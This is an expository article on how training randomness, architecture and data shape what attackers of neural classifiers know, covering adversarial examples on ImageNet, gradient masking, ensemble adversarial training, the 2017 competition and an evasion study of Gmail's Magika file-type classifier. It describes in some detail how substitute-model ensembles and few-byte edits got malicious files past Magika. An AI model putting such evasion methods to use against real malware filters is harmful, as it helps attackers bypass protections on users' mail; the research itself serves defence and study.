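# Trained neural networks as functions of data and training randomness in security analysis

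## Training as a function with a random input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each label the photograph might carry. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums before passing the results to the next layer. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture. Training sets the values of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights. A large language model has billions of parameters.

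The loss is a number that grows as a network's output moves away from the right answer for a training example. Engineers usually reduce it with stochastic gradient descent, which works through the data one example or one small batch at a time. For each batch, the program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little, and then moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of this step. The method is called stochastic because each batch is a random sample standing in for the whole dataset. As a result, two people who train the same architecture on the same data will usually end up with different parameters.

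That matters for security. An attacker may want to fool a network, find out whose records went into it, or plant a flaw in it, and any of these can depend on which of the possible networks came out of training. To state exactly what an attacker of an image classifier has and lacks, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, wrote training as a function:

h = train(H, X, Y, r)

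Here H is the architecture, X the training inputs, Y their labels and r the training randomness, meaning every random choice made during training. The result h is the trained model. The procedure "train" includes the learning rate, the loss, the number of passes through the data and any defence the engineers build into training. A training run is one complete execution of the function.

The idea of training as a function with a random input predates its use in security. In *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) treated a learning algorithm as a function of a training set and a random element r, such as a network's initial weights. They wanted to bound the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. They assumed that r is independent of the training set, partly to simplify the calculations and partly because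 a program's random draws generally don't depend on the data. This assumption lets a researcher hold the data fixed and redraw r, but it fails if an attacker chooses the data after seeing r.

### What goes into r

Training first uses randomness to set the initial weights. If all the weights in a layer started out equal, they would all receive the same gradient and never learn different things, so programs start them at small random values.

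Data order is the next source of randomness. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 language models with software that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Many image classifiers also train on augmented data. The program crops, flips or recolours each picture at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step, which helps prevent it from relying too heavily on any of them. Some developers add noise to the gradients to hide the contribution of individual records. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists all of these, along with the random split of examples into training and test sets.

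Physical randomness, such as thermal noise, arrives too slowly to supply all the random numbers training needs. Programs instead use a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed algorithm that takes a starting number, the seed, and produces a long sequence that looks random. For a layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, one common method draws the weights uniformly from the range −√(6/150) to √(6/150), which is −0.2 to 0.2. For each weight, the program takes the next whole number u from the generator, which lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴, and sets the weight to 0.4 × u/2⁶⁴ − 0.2.

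So r may run to billions of numbers while the seed that generates them fits on a sticky note. Anyone who knows the seed and the software can compute the entire sequence, which is why, as Prabhu and colleagues explain, a security-sensitive application should keep its seed secret and pick it from a range too large to search. (Tampering with the generator itself is another matter, and a later section deals with it.)

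A seed fixes only the parts of r that the software generates from it. *Reproducibility* (2018), a page of notes for the training library PyTorch, warns that Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own random number generators, which need separate seeds. Separate seeds can also be useful for studying one source of randomness at a time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses one seed each for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and varies one while keeping the other two fixed, with 4,000 training runs per experiment. When all three seeds were fixed, every run produced the same network.

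### Why the same seed can give another model

Rounding keeps some setups from behaving so well. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 twice, so the total is 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

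Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Working from left to right gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The essay also reports that eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

A network's layers consist largely of long sums, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores. In one common method, the atomic add, each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes. The chip guarantees that every share is added, but not in what order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, point out that adding the shares this way amounts to shuffling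 the list before summing it. When they shuffled a million high-precision numbers, the total changed by a few parts in 10¹⁵. Such tiny differences can compound during training because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

GPU computations are not random in general. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Running a language model forward, from text to prediction, typically involves no atomic adds. Among the operations common in language models, the essay names one exception, the backward pass of FlashAttention, which is a fast method for computing gradients through part of the network. This exception affects training because training uses gradients.

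Changing the chip can also change the order of addition, because software libraries pick different summation orders for different GPU types. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications on three NVIDIA chips. None gave identical bits on all three chips with the usual library, but all seven did when the order of addition was fixed in advance. According to PyTorch's documentation, one optional feature times several algorithms and keeps the fastest, so noisy timings can make even a single machine switch algorithms between runs.

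Differences of this kind between runs with the same seed are called hardware nondeterminism. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that, unlike dropout or data order, hardware nondeterminism cannot be seeded. An engineer can only leave it on or turn it off, and turning it off made the computation about 15% slower in the library tested. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that runs on ordinary processors agreed perfectly once the training algorithm contained no randomness. It found that some disagreement remained on specialised chips, and called this unavoidable. "Unavoidable" now looks too strong, because PyTorch has a setting that forces repeatable algorithms where they exist and stops with an error where they do not. Even so, PyTorch does not promise an exact match across software releases or types of machine.

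H, X, Y and r therefore do not always determine h. When hardware nondeterminism is enabled, the order of the additions acts as another input, which nobody chose or recorded.

### A model with one weight

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what r does. It has a single weight w, and for an input x its output is wx. The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to w is (wx − y)x. With a learning rate of 0.5, each training step replaces w by

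w − 0.5(wx − y)x

There are two training examples, A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0), written as (x, y). The same input has the answer 1 in A and 0 in B, so the weight with the lowest average loss is 0.5. The program trains on each example once. A step on A moves the weight w halfway towards 1, and a step on B moves it halfway towards 0. The random input r consists of two coin flips. The first sets the starting weight to 0 or 1, and the second sets the order of the examples to AB or BA.

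| Starting weight | Order | After the first example | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AB | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | BA | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | AB | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | BA | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With the data, architecture and procedure all fixed, training produced three different models: 0.25 with probability one quarter, 0.5 with probability one half, and 0.75 with probability one quarter. Training on fixed data therefore gives a distribution of models, and each run is one draw from it.

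"The data" here must mean an ordered list of rows. Suppose r sets the starting value to 0 and has training use the first row first. If A is in the first row, the result is 0.25. If the rows are swapped, the same r gives 0.5. Elisseeff and colleagues noted more generally that swapping two training examples can change the outcome even when r is fixed.

Real networks also vary with the random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, all with the same source texts, code and settings. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. Agreement between seeds on those answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore get similar scores while getting different questions wrong, and which questions a model gets wrong may matter a good deal to an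 attacker.

The toy is misleading in one respect. Each step halves the influence of the starting weight, so that influence would vanish with enough passes through the data. In large networks, the influence of the starting weights does not fade this way. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that after 64 passes, varying the initial weights alone spread the accuracy scores almost as widely as varying every source of randomness.

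Suppose an attacker wants to get x = 1 past a filter that blocks any input for which the model's output is 0.4 or more. The output for x = 1 is w, so the attack works only if w is below 0.4, which holds for one of the four equally likely draws of r. A white-box attacker has the trained model's parameters, so they can read w and know whether the attack will work. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and may or may not be able to query the model. Without queries, a black-box attacker who knows the architecture, the data and the whole training procedure still has only a one in four chance of success. A single query with x = 1 would return w and show whether the attack will work.

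The toy example also shows that the training function is not invertible in general. A final weight of 0.5 could have come from a start at 0 with order BA or from a start at 1 with order AB. But final weights of 0.25 and 0.75 each have only one possible origin, so half the time someone who knows the data and the procedure could recover r exactly.

Something similar is true of much larger models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from four seeds on the same text, about 10 billion tokens (word fragments), in the same order. They then fed random inputs to each trained model and to sets of untrained initial weights, picked out the outputs that both tended to favour, and checked whether those outputs rose and fell together. Every trained model matched its own initial weights, and none of the mismatched pairs they report passed the test.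 Long training therefore does not necessarily erase every trace of r. The test needs a candidate set of initial weights to compare against, so it can confirm a guess about r but cannot invert the function to produce one.

### Three questions for every case

Attackers differ in how much they know of H, X, Y, r and h, and knowing one does not imply knowing the rest. The architecture may be public while the data are private. A company may publish a model's parameters without recording the seed, let alone the order in which its chips added numbers.

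NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks independently by what the attacker controls and what the attacker knows. Its list of what an attacker might control closely matches the formula: some of the training examples (X), sometimes their labels (Y), the model's parameters (h), and the source code, which includes the random number generator and therefore r. For example, someone who slips a few pages into a web-scale dataset controls a little of X and may know nothing else.

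An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it depends on what the experimenter redraws between attempts, which can be the inputs, the training data, r, or some mixture. In the filter attack, an experimenter who trains one model, happens to get w = 0.25, and repeats the attack on it a thousand times will report a success rate of 100%. Redrawing both coin flips for each attempt gives 25%. Redrawing only the order gives 50% if the starting weight is 0 and 0% if it is 1.

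## Three kinds of attacker on ImageNet classifiers

In an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues used the training function to define three kinds of attacker. They were studying adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Their main experiments targeted ImageNet classifiers such as Google's Inception v3. ImageNet is a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

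| Attacker | train | H | X, Y | r | h | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | not needed |
| Interactive black-box | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Non-interactive black-box | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Black-box attacker in the paper's experiments | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

All of these attackers can also collect new examples from the same source as the training data. A query returns the target's predicted label but not its scores for the other labels.

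The attacker receives m test photographs x₁, …, xₘ with correct labels y₁, …, yₘ and returns altered versions x₁′, …, xₘ′. No colour value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, the budget. The attack's success is the target's error rate on the altered photographs:

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[argmax h(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ]

Here argmax h(xᵢ′) is the label with the highest score, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This rate includes photographs the model would have got wrong anyway. Inception v3 misclassifies 22% of ImageNet's test photographs without an attack, so an error rate of 27% under attack is an increase of only 5 percentage points.

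The sum is over photographs, and h is a single trained network. With 10,000 test photographs, the number used in the ImageNet experiments, an error rate near one third has a 95% margin of about ±0.9 percentage points. That margin covers the choice of photographs but not r, so the error rate from a second training run of the same network could differ by more.

### What the attacker gains from h

The white-box attacker's list includes h, but an attacker who has train, H, X, Y and r can obtain h by running the training. Providing h therefore only saves the attacker from running it, unless the hardware is nondeterministic. In that case h is worth having, because r does not capture hardware nondeterminism and a rerun may produce a different model.

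In practice, h and the architecture are the items useful to an attacker. The paper's white-box attacks compute how the loss changes as each colour value changes, which requires the parameters but no other information about the training run. An attacker who downloaded the parameters could therefore carry out all of these attacks without knowing X, Y or r.

The black-box attackers in the last row of the table don't fit the formal definition, which requires that they have no access to the target's training data. As Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, the attackers in the experiments did use that data. They were therefore missing only r, and with r they could have rebuilt the target and become white-box attackers.

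They used substitute models with a different architecture from the target's, rather than the same architecture trained with another r, because attacks prepared that way worked better against the defended networks. The experiments therefore test transfer between architectures, not between seeds of one architecture, which the Gmail case covers.

Tramèr and colleagues defined the interactive attacker for completeness and did not test one. They noted that a target that returns its scores reveals a lot to an attacker, who can estimate the gradient without the parameters by changing one colour value at a time and measuring how the scores change. Done naively, this is slow, because a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, the size Inception networks take, has 268,203 colour values, and each needs its own query. If the target returns only labels, the attacker can instead use them to train a substitute.

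### More knowledge cannot weaken an attacker

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. They can ignore the parameters, train the same substitute and submit the same altered photographs. They can also simulate any query by running h themselves. So the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best black-box attack. (The same holds for privacy attacks, where the open question is how much the parameters add.)

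The rule applies to the best attack of each kind, and a particular white-box attack may be weak. The rule gives researchers an easy way to check a defence. If a black-box attack causes more errors than the white-box attack used in the evaluation, the white-box attack was too weak and the defence is less effective than it appeared.

Tramèr and colleagues applied this check to adversarial training, the most widely used defence. During training, the program alters some of the photographs with an attack and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. Strong attacks take many steps and are expensive to run on a dataset the size of ImageNet, so engineers had used a single-step attack:

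x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(h(x), y_LL))

Here y_LL is the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss for that label with respect to the colour values. Each colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction makes y_LL more likely. The budget was 16 out of 256 brightness levels.

This white-box attack produced an error rate of 69.6% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 26.6% on an adversarially trained one, less than five percentage points above the error rate on unmodified photographs. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the same kind of single-step perturbation on another network and transferred it to the adversarially trained model, the error rate rose to 36.3%. The attack was therefore more effective without knowledge of the target's parameters, so the white-box result alone would overstate the model's robustness.

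They then improved the white-box attack with a small change. The new attack moves every colour value up or down at random by half the budget, then uses the other half for a gradient step from the new position. This raised the error rate on the adversarially trained network to 64.8%.

Around its test photographs, the defended network's gradients were less useful to an attacker than random moves. An attack with two gradient steps caused 58.3% error, less than the attack that replaced the first step with a random move. For an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps caused more error (86.3%) than a random step followed by a gradient step (80.0%).

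The random step does not help every attacker. The best attack for someone who has the defended network's parameters can work poorly without them. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the randomised perturbations on another undefended network, Inception v4, and transferred them to the defended network, its error rate was only 31.4%.

### Gradient masking

Researchers call this failure gradient masking. The defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but does not correct the network's mistakes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe it as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the boundaries between classes. Perturbations computed on an undefended network therefore still make the defended network misclassify photographs.

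An invented example with one dimension shows the mechanism. Suppose an attacker can shift a photograph by an amount d between −1 and 1, and a network misclassifies it when the loss exceeds 3. An ordinary network has the loss 2 + d. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so a single-step attack moves to d = 1, where the loss reaches 3. The defended network has a ripple on top of the same slope:

L(d) = 2 + d − 0.2 sin(10d)

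The angle is in radians. At d = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so the single-step attack moves to d = −1. The loss there is 0.89, down from 2, so the attack has made the photograph easier to classify. An attacker who computes the step on the ordinary network moves to d = 1, where the defended network's loss is 3.11, and succeeds.

The random step also works in the example. It moves the attacker to d = 0.5 or d = −0.5, and the slope is about 0.43 at both points, so the attacker uses the remaining half of the budget to increase d by 0.5. This takes the attacker to d = 1 in the first case and back to 0 in the second, so the randomised attack succeeds half the time on a photograph where the plain attack always fails.

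Such ripples in Inception v3 are an unintended result of adversarial training. This training is supposed to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget, but here it minimises the loss only on the perturbation that the single-step attack finds. That loss can fall because the network becomes harder to fool, or because its gradients change so that the single-step attack finds only harmless perturbations. The training objective does not distinguish between them, and gradient descent apparently reaches the second more easily.

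Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the loss after a single-step attack with the loss after a strong many-step attack. The single-step loss was 19% of the many-step loss on ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version.

### Training on other networks' perturbations

The masking arises because the network being trained also supplies the gradients for the attacks it trains on. Ensemble adversarial training adds attacks computed on a few ordinary networks that were trained beforehand and frozen. Each training batch uses perturbations from either the defended network or one of the frozen ones, chosen at random. Changes to the defended network cannot weaken the perturbations that come from the frozen networks.

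In the formula, the frozen networks are part of "train". Each came from a training run with its own architecture and r, so the defended model depends on several sets of random draws. The paper's black-box attacker knows the frozen networks' architectures but not their parameters.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the defence with attacks transferred from three networks that had not been used in its training, and recorded the worst error rate over 20 attacks.

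| Version of Inception v3 | No attack | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Trained on its own perturbations | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Two frozen networks added | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Three frozen networks added | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

With three frozen networks, the error rate under the worst transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on untouched photographs rose by about two points. The improvement under attack is much larger than the sampling margin, but the difference between using two and three frozen networks is not. The main benefit seems to come from using outside perturbations at all.

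The check from the previous part gives mixed results here. With three frozen networks, the white-box attack is stronger than the transferred ones, as expected. With two, the transferred attack is still stronger (34.0% against 30.0%), so some masking must have remained. The ratio of single-step loss to strong-attack loss fits this pattern. It recovered to 13% with two frozen networks and to 18% with three, which is close to the ordinary network's 19%.

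The defence did not protect the networks from a competent white-box attacker. Tramèr and colleagues report that attacks with several steps, or with a random step first, did about as much damage to these networks as to the network trained on its own perturbations. On that network, the random-step attack caused 64.8% error. They claimed protection only against attackers who have neither the network's parameters nor query access to it, and who therefore have to rely on perturbations that transfer from other networks.

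The ImageNet comparison uses one trained network per row, so we can't tell from the table whether the gain would survive retraining. In smaller experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the researchers retrained the attacker's substitutes with different seeds so that they would not attack with the same networks that had supplied the practice perturbations. This changed the training randomness of the substitutes but not the target's r.

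### What the generalisation bound assumes

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to hope that the defence would work against attacks it had not been trained on. Suppose the training set holds N perturbed examples from k known attacks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, every model in the class satisfies

|training error − error under a future attack| ≤ disc + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

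The Rademacher complexity, R_N, measures how well models in the class can fit random labels, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The last term also shrinks with more data. The argument depends on the first term, disc, which does not shrink as data is added.

Any two models from the class agree on some fraction of the images produced by a training attack and on some fraction of the images from the future attack. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of models, is the discrepancy for that training attack, and disc is the average discrepancy over the k training attacks. A small value means that the future attack resembles the training attacks in every way that models in the class could detect.

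The guarantee therefore assumes that new attacks are not very different from the training attacks, which is a strange assumption to make about an attacker. The assumption is also hard to satisfy for large networks, because their class probably contains two networks that agree on all the images from the training attacks and disagree on nearly all the images from the new ones. Then disc is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative, since two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

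The bound has the advantage of holding for all models in the class at once, so it covers whichever model r produces, and retraining cannot break it. But to achieve this, disc takes the worst pair over the whole class, including networks that no training run would produce. The proof also assumes training only on perturbations from the frozen networks, whereas the actual runs also used clean photographs and the network's own perturbations.

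### The 2017 competition

A public contest soon tested whether attackers would stay close to the training attacks. Google Brain organised it for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. Participants submitted programs that attacked or defended ImageNet-style classifiers, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. Attack programs could not query a defence and had about five seconds per image. They could change each pixel value by no more than a limit drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255.

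Tramèr and colleagues entered a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, trained with their method. It won the first development round against 69 other submissions, with 95.3% average accuracy on the attacked images. They then released the model publicly, so the attack teams had its parameters.

In the final round, on 5,000 secret photographs, Kurakin and colleagues recorded an accuracy for this network of 77.3% on average and 1.9% against the most effective attack. It finished 56th of 107 defences. The release probably caused much of the drop, but the attacks had also improved from round to round, so the drop does not isolate the value of h.

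The winning attack came from TSAIL, a team at Tsinghua University. The team reasoned that a single step underfits the substitute model, while many steps overfit it and produce perturbations that fail on other models. Their attack took ten steps and kept a running sum of past gradients, called momentum, so that one odd gradient could not change the perturbation's direction too much. It also attacked eight networks at once by averaging their outputs. Tramèr and colleagues had trained three of the eight with frozen helpers.

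The same team won the defence track with a separate network designed to subtract the perturbation before classification. Its average accuracy was 95.3%, but one attack reduced it to 11.8%. Another entry, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released Inception ResNet v2, averaged 87.2% but never fell below 53.6%.

The average score measures how well a classifier would do against an attacker who picks a submitted attack at random. A real attacker who can find out which attack works will use that one, so the minimum score is the better guide to security, though it covers only the submitted attacks.

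The second-placed defence also built on the released network, adding random resizing and padding to each image. This randomness enters at classification, after training has ended, so it is not part of r. An attacker who knows h completely still does not know how the defence will resize and pad a given image.

### How later attacks broke the black-box defence

The strongest evidence against ensemble adversarial training comes from attackers who never saw the target's parameters, since these are the attackers it was meant to stop. Sangxia Huang, runner-up in both attack tracks, built the attack using a set of networks that excluded the two defended versions of Inception v3. The resulting images fooled those two networks about 60% of the time. The set did include the released Inception ResNet v2, which had gone through the same kind of training, and this may have helped the attack.

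Five years later, attackers no longer needed such a related network. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an attack computed on only four undefended networks. The attack fooled all three ensemble-trained networks more than 86% of the time.

| Ensemble-trained target | Worst transferred attack, Tramèr and colleagues | Huang's attack, 2017 | Attack from four undefended networks, 2022 |
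|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 34.0% | 62.8% | 91.3% |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 33.4% | 58.1% | 90.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 27.0% | parameters known | 86.6% |

The columns use different test photographs, so the exact gaps mean little, but that difference can't plausibly explain a rise from 34% to 91%. The networks and h are the same throughout the table, and only the attacks improved. The new attacks were evidently not "close" to the old ones in the sense the bound requires.

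The competition's winning defence did no better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) attacked it with perturbations computed on one ResNet-50, a standard undefended network, and the best attack succeeded 98.1% of the time. The same attack succeeded 60.9% of the time against an adversarially trained model. Even weak attacks succeeded about 40% of the time against that model, which suggests that the success rate includes images it misclassifies without any attack.

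Researchers still use material from the 2017 competition, mostly as a target for attacks. For example, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a new transfer attack on the competition's ImageNet-compatible images.

Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks made poor substitutes, because their masked gradients produced weak perturbations even against undefended targets. That finding has since reversed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that adversarially trained networks now make better substitutes than ordinary ones, probably because modern adversarial training uses several gradient steps and leaves the network with informative gradients. A company that publishes a robust model may therefore also help attackers target other people's models.

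### ImageNet robustness in 2025 and 2026

Evaluation has changed the most. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Three use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients cannot stop it. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models. It also accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence, so that it can report the best known estimate of each model's accuracy under attack (its robust accuracy).

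The leaderboard's standard perturbation budget for ImageNet is 4/255, about a quarter of what Tramèr and colleagues allowed, so the new figures are not comparable with the old ones. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the 30 listed models averaged 46.7% robust accuracy at this budget and 73.1% accuracy on clean photographs. Their accuracy on clean photographs was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architectures.

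The best models do considerably better. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report accuracy under AutoAttack of 62.3% for the network Swin-L and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L. Each figure comes from a single set of parameters tested on 1,000 photographs, a sample size that gives a margin of error of about ±3 points.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) achieved even higher robust accuracy in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with a vision transformer they adversarially trained on a web-scale dataset, beating the previous record by 11.4 points. They report 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% accuracy on clean photographs. An attacker with the parameters can still cause an error on 29% of photographs, using changes of at most four brightness levels.

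More training data alone may not make classifiers robust to attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2% drop in attack success, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4% drop.

Gradient masking keeps appearing in new defences. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trained small image classifiers by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of minimising the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, these classifiers had about 56% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, compared with 5% for classifiers trained ordinarily. The advantage nearly disappeared under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, where the figures were 16.7% and 15.4%.

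Sometimes only an attack built for a particular defence exposes the masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann, Tramèr and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that combines a network's internal signals at several noisy image resolutions. Tailored attacks cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of the evaluation overstated the attacks' success because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed.

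All these numbers depend on the budget in the success formula, but attackers can make changes the budget doesn't allow. Tramèr and colleagues had already seen this on MNIST. Two classifiers that resisted small changes to each pixel fell to 65% accuracy when the attacker first rotated the digit by 20 degrees, and to under 50% when the attacker also flipped five random pixels.

Reznik and colleagues set no budget. They used an image generator and a search that needs only the classifiers' outputs to make pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each person's choice matched only one of the two networks, so on average those networks could agree with people only about half the time. A more informative comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices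 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

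## Hidden training randomness in Gmail's file-type classifier

The ImageNet experiments tested transfer between architectures, so they don't show how much protection a secret r gives by itself. A study of Magika, the small neural network Gmail uses to identify the file types of attachments, comes closer to showing this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) first attacked Magika and then tried to protect it with several kinds of secret, starting with a new random seed.

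### Why Gmail was open to a white-box attack

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take a lot of time and computing power, so Gmail works in stages. It first checks for signs of known malware. Magika and some older file-type detectors then determine which specialised scanner should examine the file, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the PDF scanner may never run on it, in which case the attacker doesn't have to evade that scanner.

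Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. As Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Magika*, the original version sorted files into 113 types and took up one megabyte. They trained it on 24 million files, which took just under seven days on one consumer graphics card. The random choices in training included the initial weights, the order of the files, dropout, and an augmentation method that splices training examples together.

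Google published the code and the trained parameters. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same parameters, and confirmed it by sending test files through Gmail and comparing the results with the public model's. They had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to themselves. Because the parameters matched, an attacker could download h.

Their attack used the gradient to find the bytes that most influenced Magika's answer, then searched for replacement values. On 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, but many of those files would no longer have opened. When the researchers changed only bytes that a file can do without, such as comments, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats. They also got one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, though they had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks too.

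### Retraining with a secret seed

The simplest defence is to train a new model for Gmail with new training randomness r and keep its parameters private. The attacker can still read the public training code, collect similar files and train substitute models. This attacker is roughly the non-interactive black-box attacker from the ImageNet paper.

An attack prepared on one substitute model and changing ten bytes fooled another model 35% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with 90% for the white-box attack, but that attack had already reached about 90% at five bytes, so the gap at ten may be larger. With 1,130 files, the choice of files alone gives the 35% a margin of about ±3 points. Some of the drop may also come from the training data X, because the attacker trains on files from the same sources as the target's but not on the same files.

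The attacker can do better by training more substitutes, each with its own seed, and looking for changes that raise the average loss over all of them. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. Substitutes take little compute to train here. A full run takes 30 passes through the data, at about five and a half hours per pass, but Fratantonio and colleagues found that accuracy was already very high after the first few.

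### Why averaging over substitutes works

Let h_r be the model that training produces from r. For an altered file x′ of true type y, define

p(x′) = Pr_r[h_r(x′) ≠ y]

p(x′) is the share of possible models that x′ fools. An attacker who can't query the target and knows nothing about its r does best, on average over r, by sending the x′ with the highest p(x′). That attack succeeds with probability p*, the maximum of p(x′). The attacker can estimate p(x′) by training substitutes, each with a fresh draw of r, and counting how many of them x′ fools. Keeping r secret therefore lowers a well-resourced attacker's success rate only to p*.

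In an invented example, an attacker can choose among 100 edits to a file. One edit fools 90% of the models that training could produce, and each of the other 99 fools a different 30%. If the attacker tests the edits on one substitute model, about 30 of them work, and the attacker can't tell which is best. Picking one of those 30 at random fools the target about 32% of the time. With 20 substitutes, the best edit fools about 18 and each of the others fools about 6, so the attacker almost always finds the best edit and fools the target about 90% of the time, without learning anything more about the target's r.

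In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this. They compare an altered input's expected loss over all possible models with its average loss over N substitutes. The input with the highest average loss on the substitutes has an expected loss that falls below the highest achievable by at most twice the largest gap between the two losses. For standard networks, one part of their bound on this gap shrinks like 1/√N, so using a hundred times as many substitutes makes that part ten times smaller.

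Experiments on image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used up to 64 substitutes and found that the success rate rose with the logarithm of their number. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, though this trend must end below 100%. The substitutes differed in architecture and sometimes in training data, as well as in r, so they weren't the independent draws from one distribution that the paper's theory assumes.

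Another way to put this is Bayesian. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data D but not its parameters θ. From this attacker's point of view θ is random, because the initial weights and the batches were random. The best perturbation δ is the one that minimises the probability of the correct label, averaged over the parameters that training might have produced:

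E_{θ ~ p(θ|D)} [p(y | x + δ, θ)]

Independently trained substitutes are samples from this distribution, but each requires a full training run. Gubri and colleagues took several samples from one run. They periodically raised the learning rate to move the network to a new solution, and added noise while collecting samples around each one. In one ImageNet test, where substitute and target were both ResNet-50 networks, their method raised the attack's success rate from 57% to 85% for the same amount of training. Matching their method on ImageNet took between four and six separately trained networks. The method relies on the assumption that ordinary training produces parameters with roughly their Bayesian probabilities, and they cite evidence for this but no proof.

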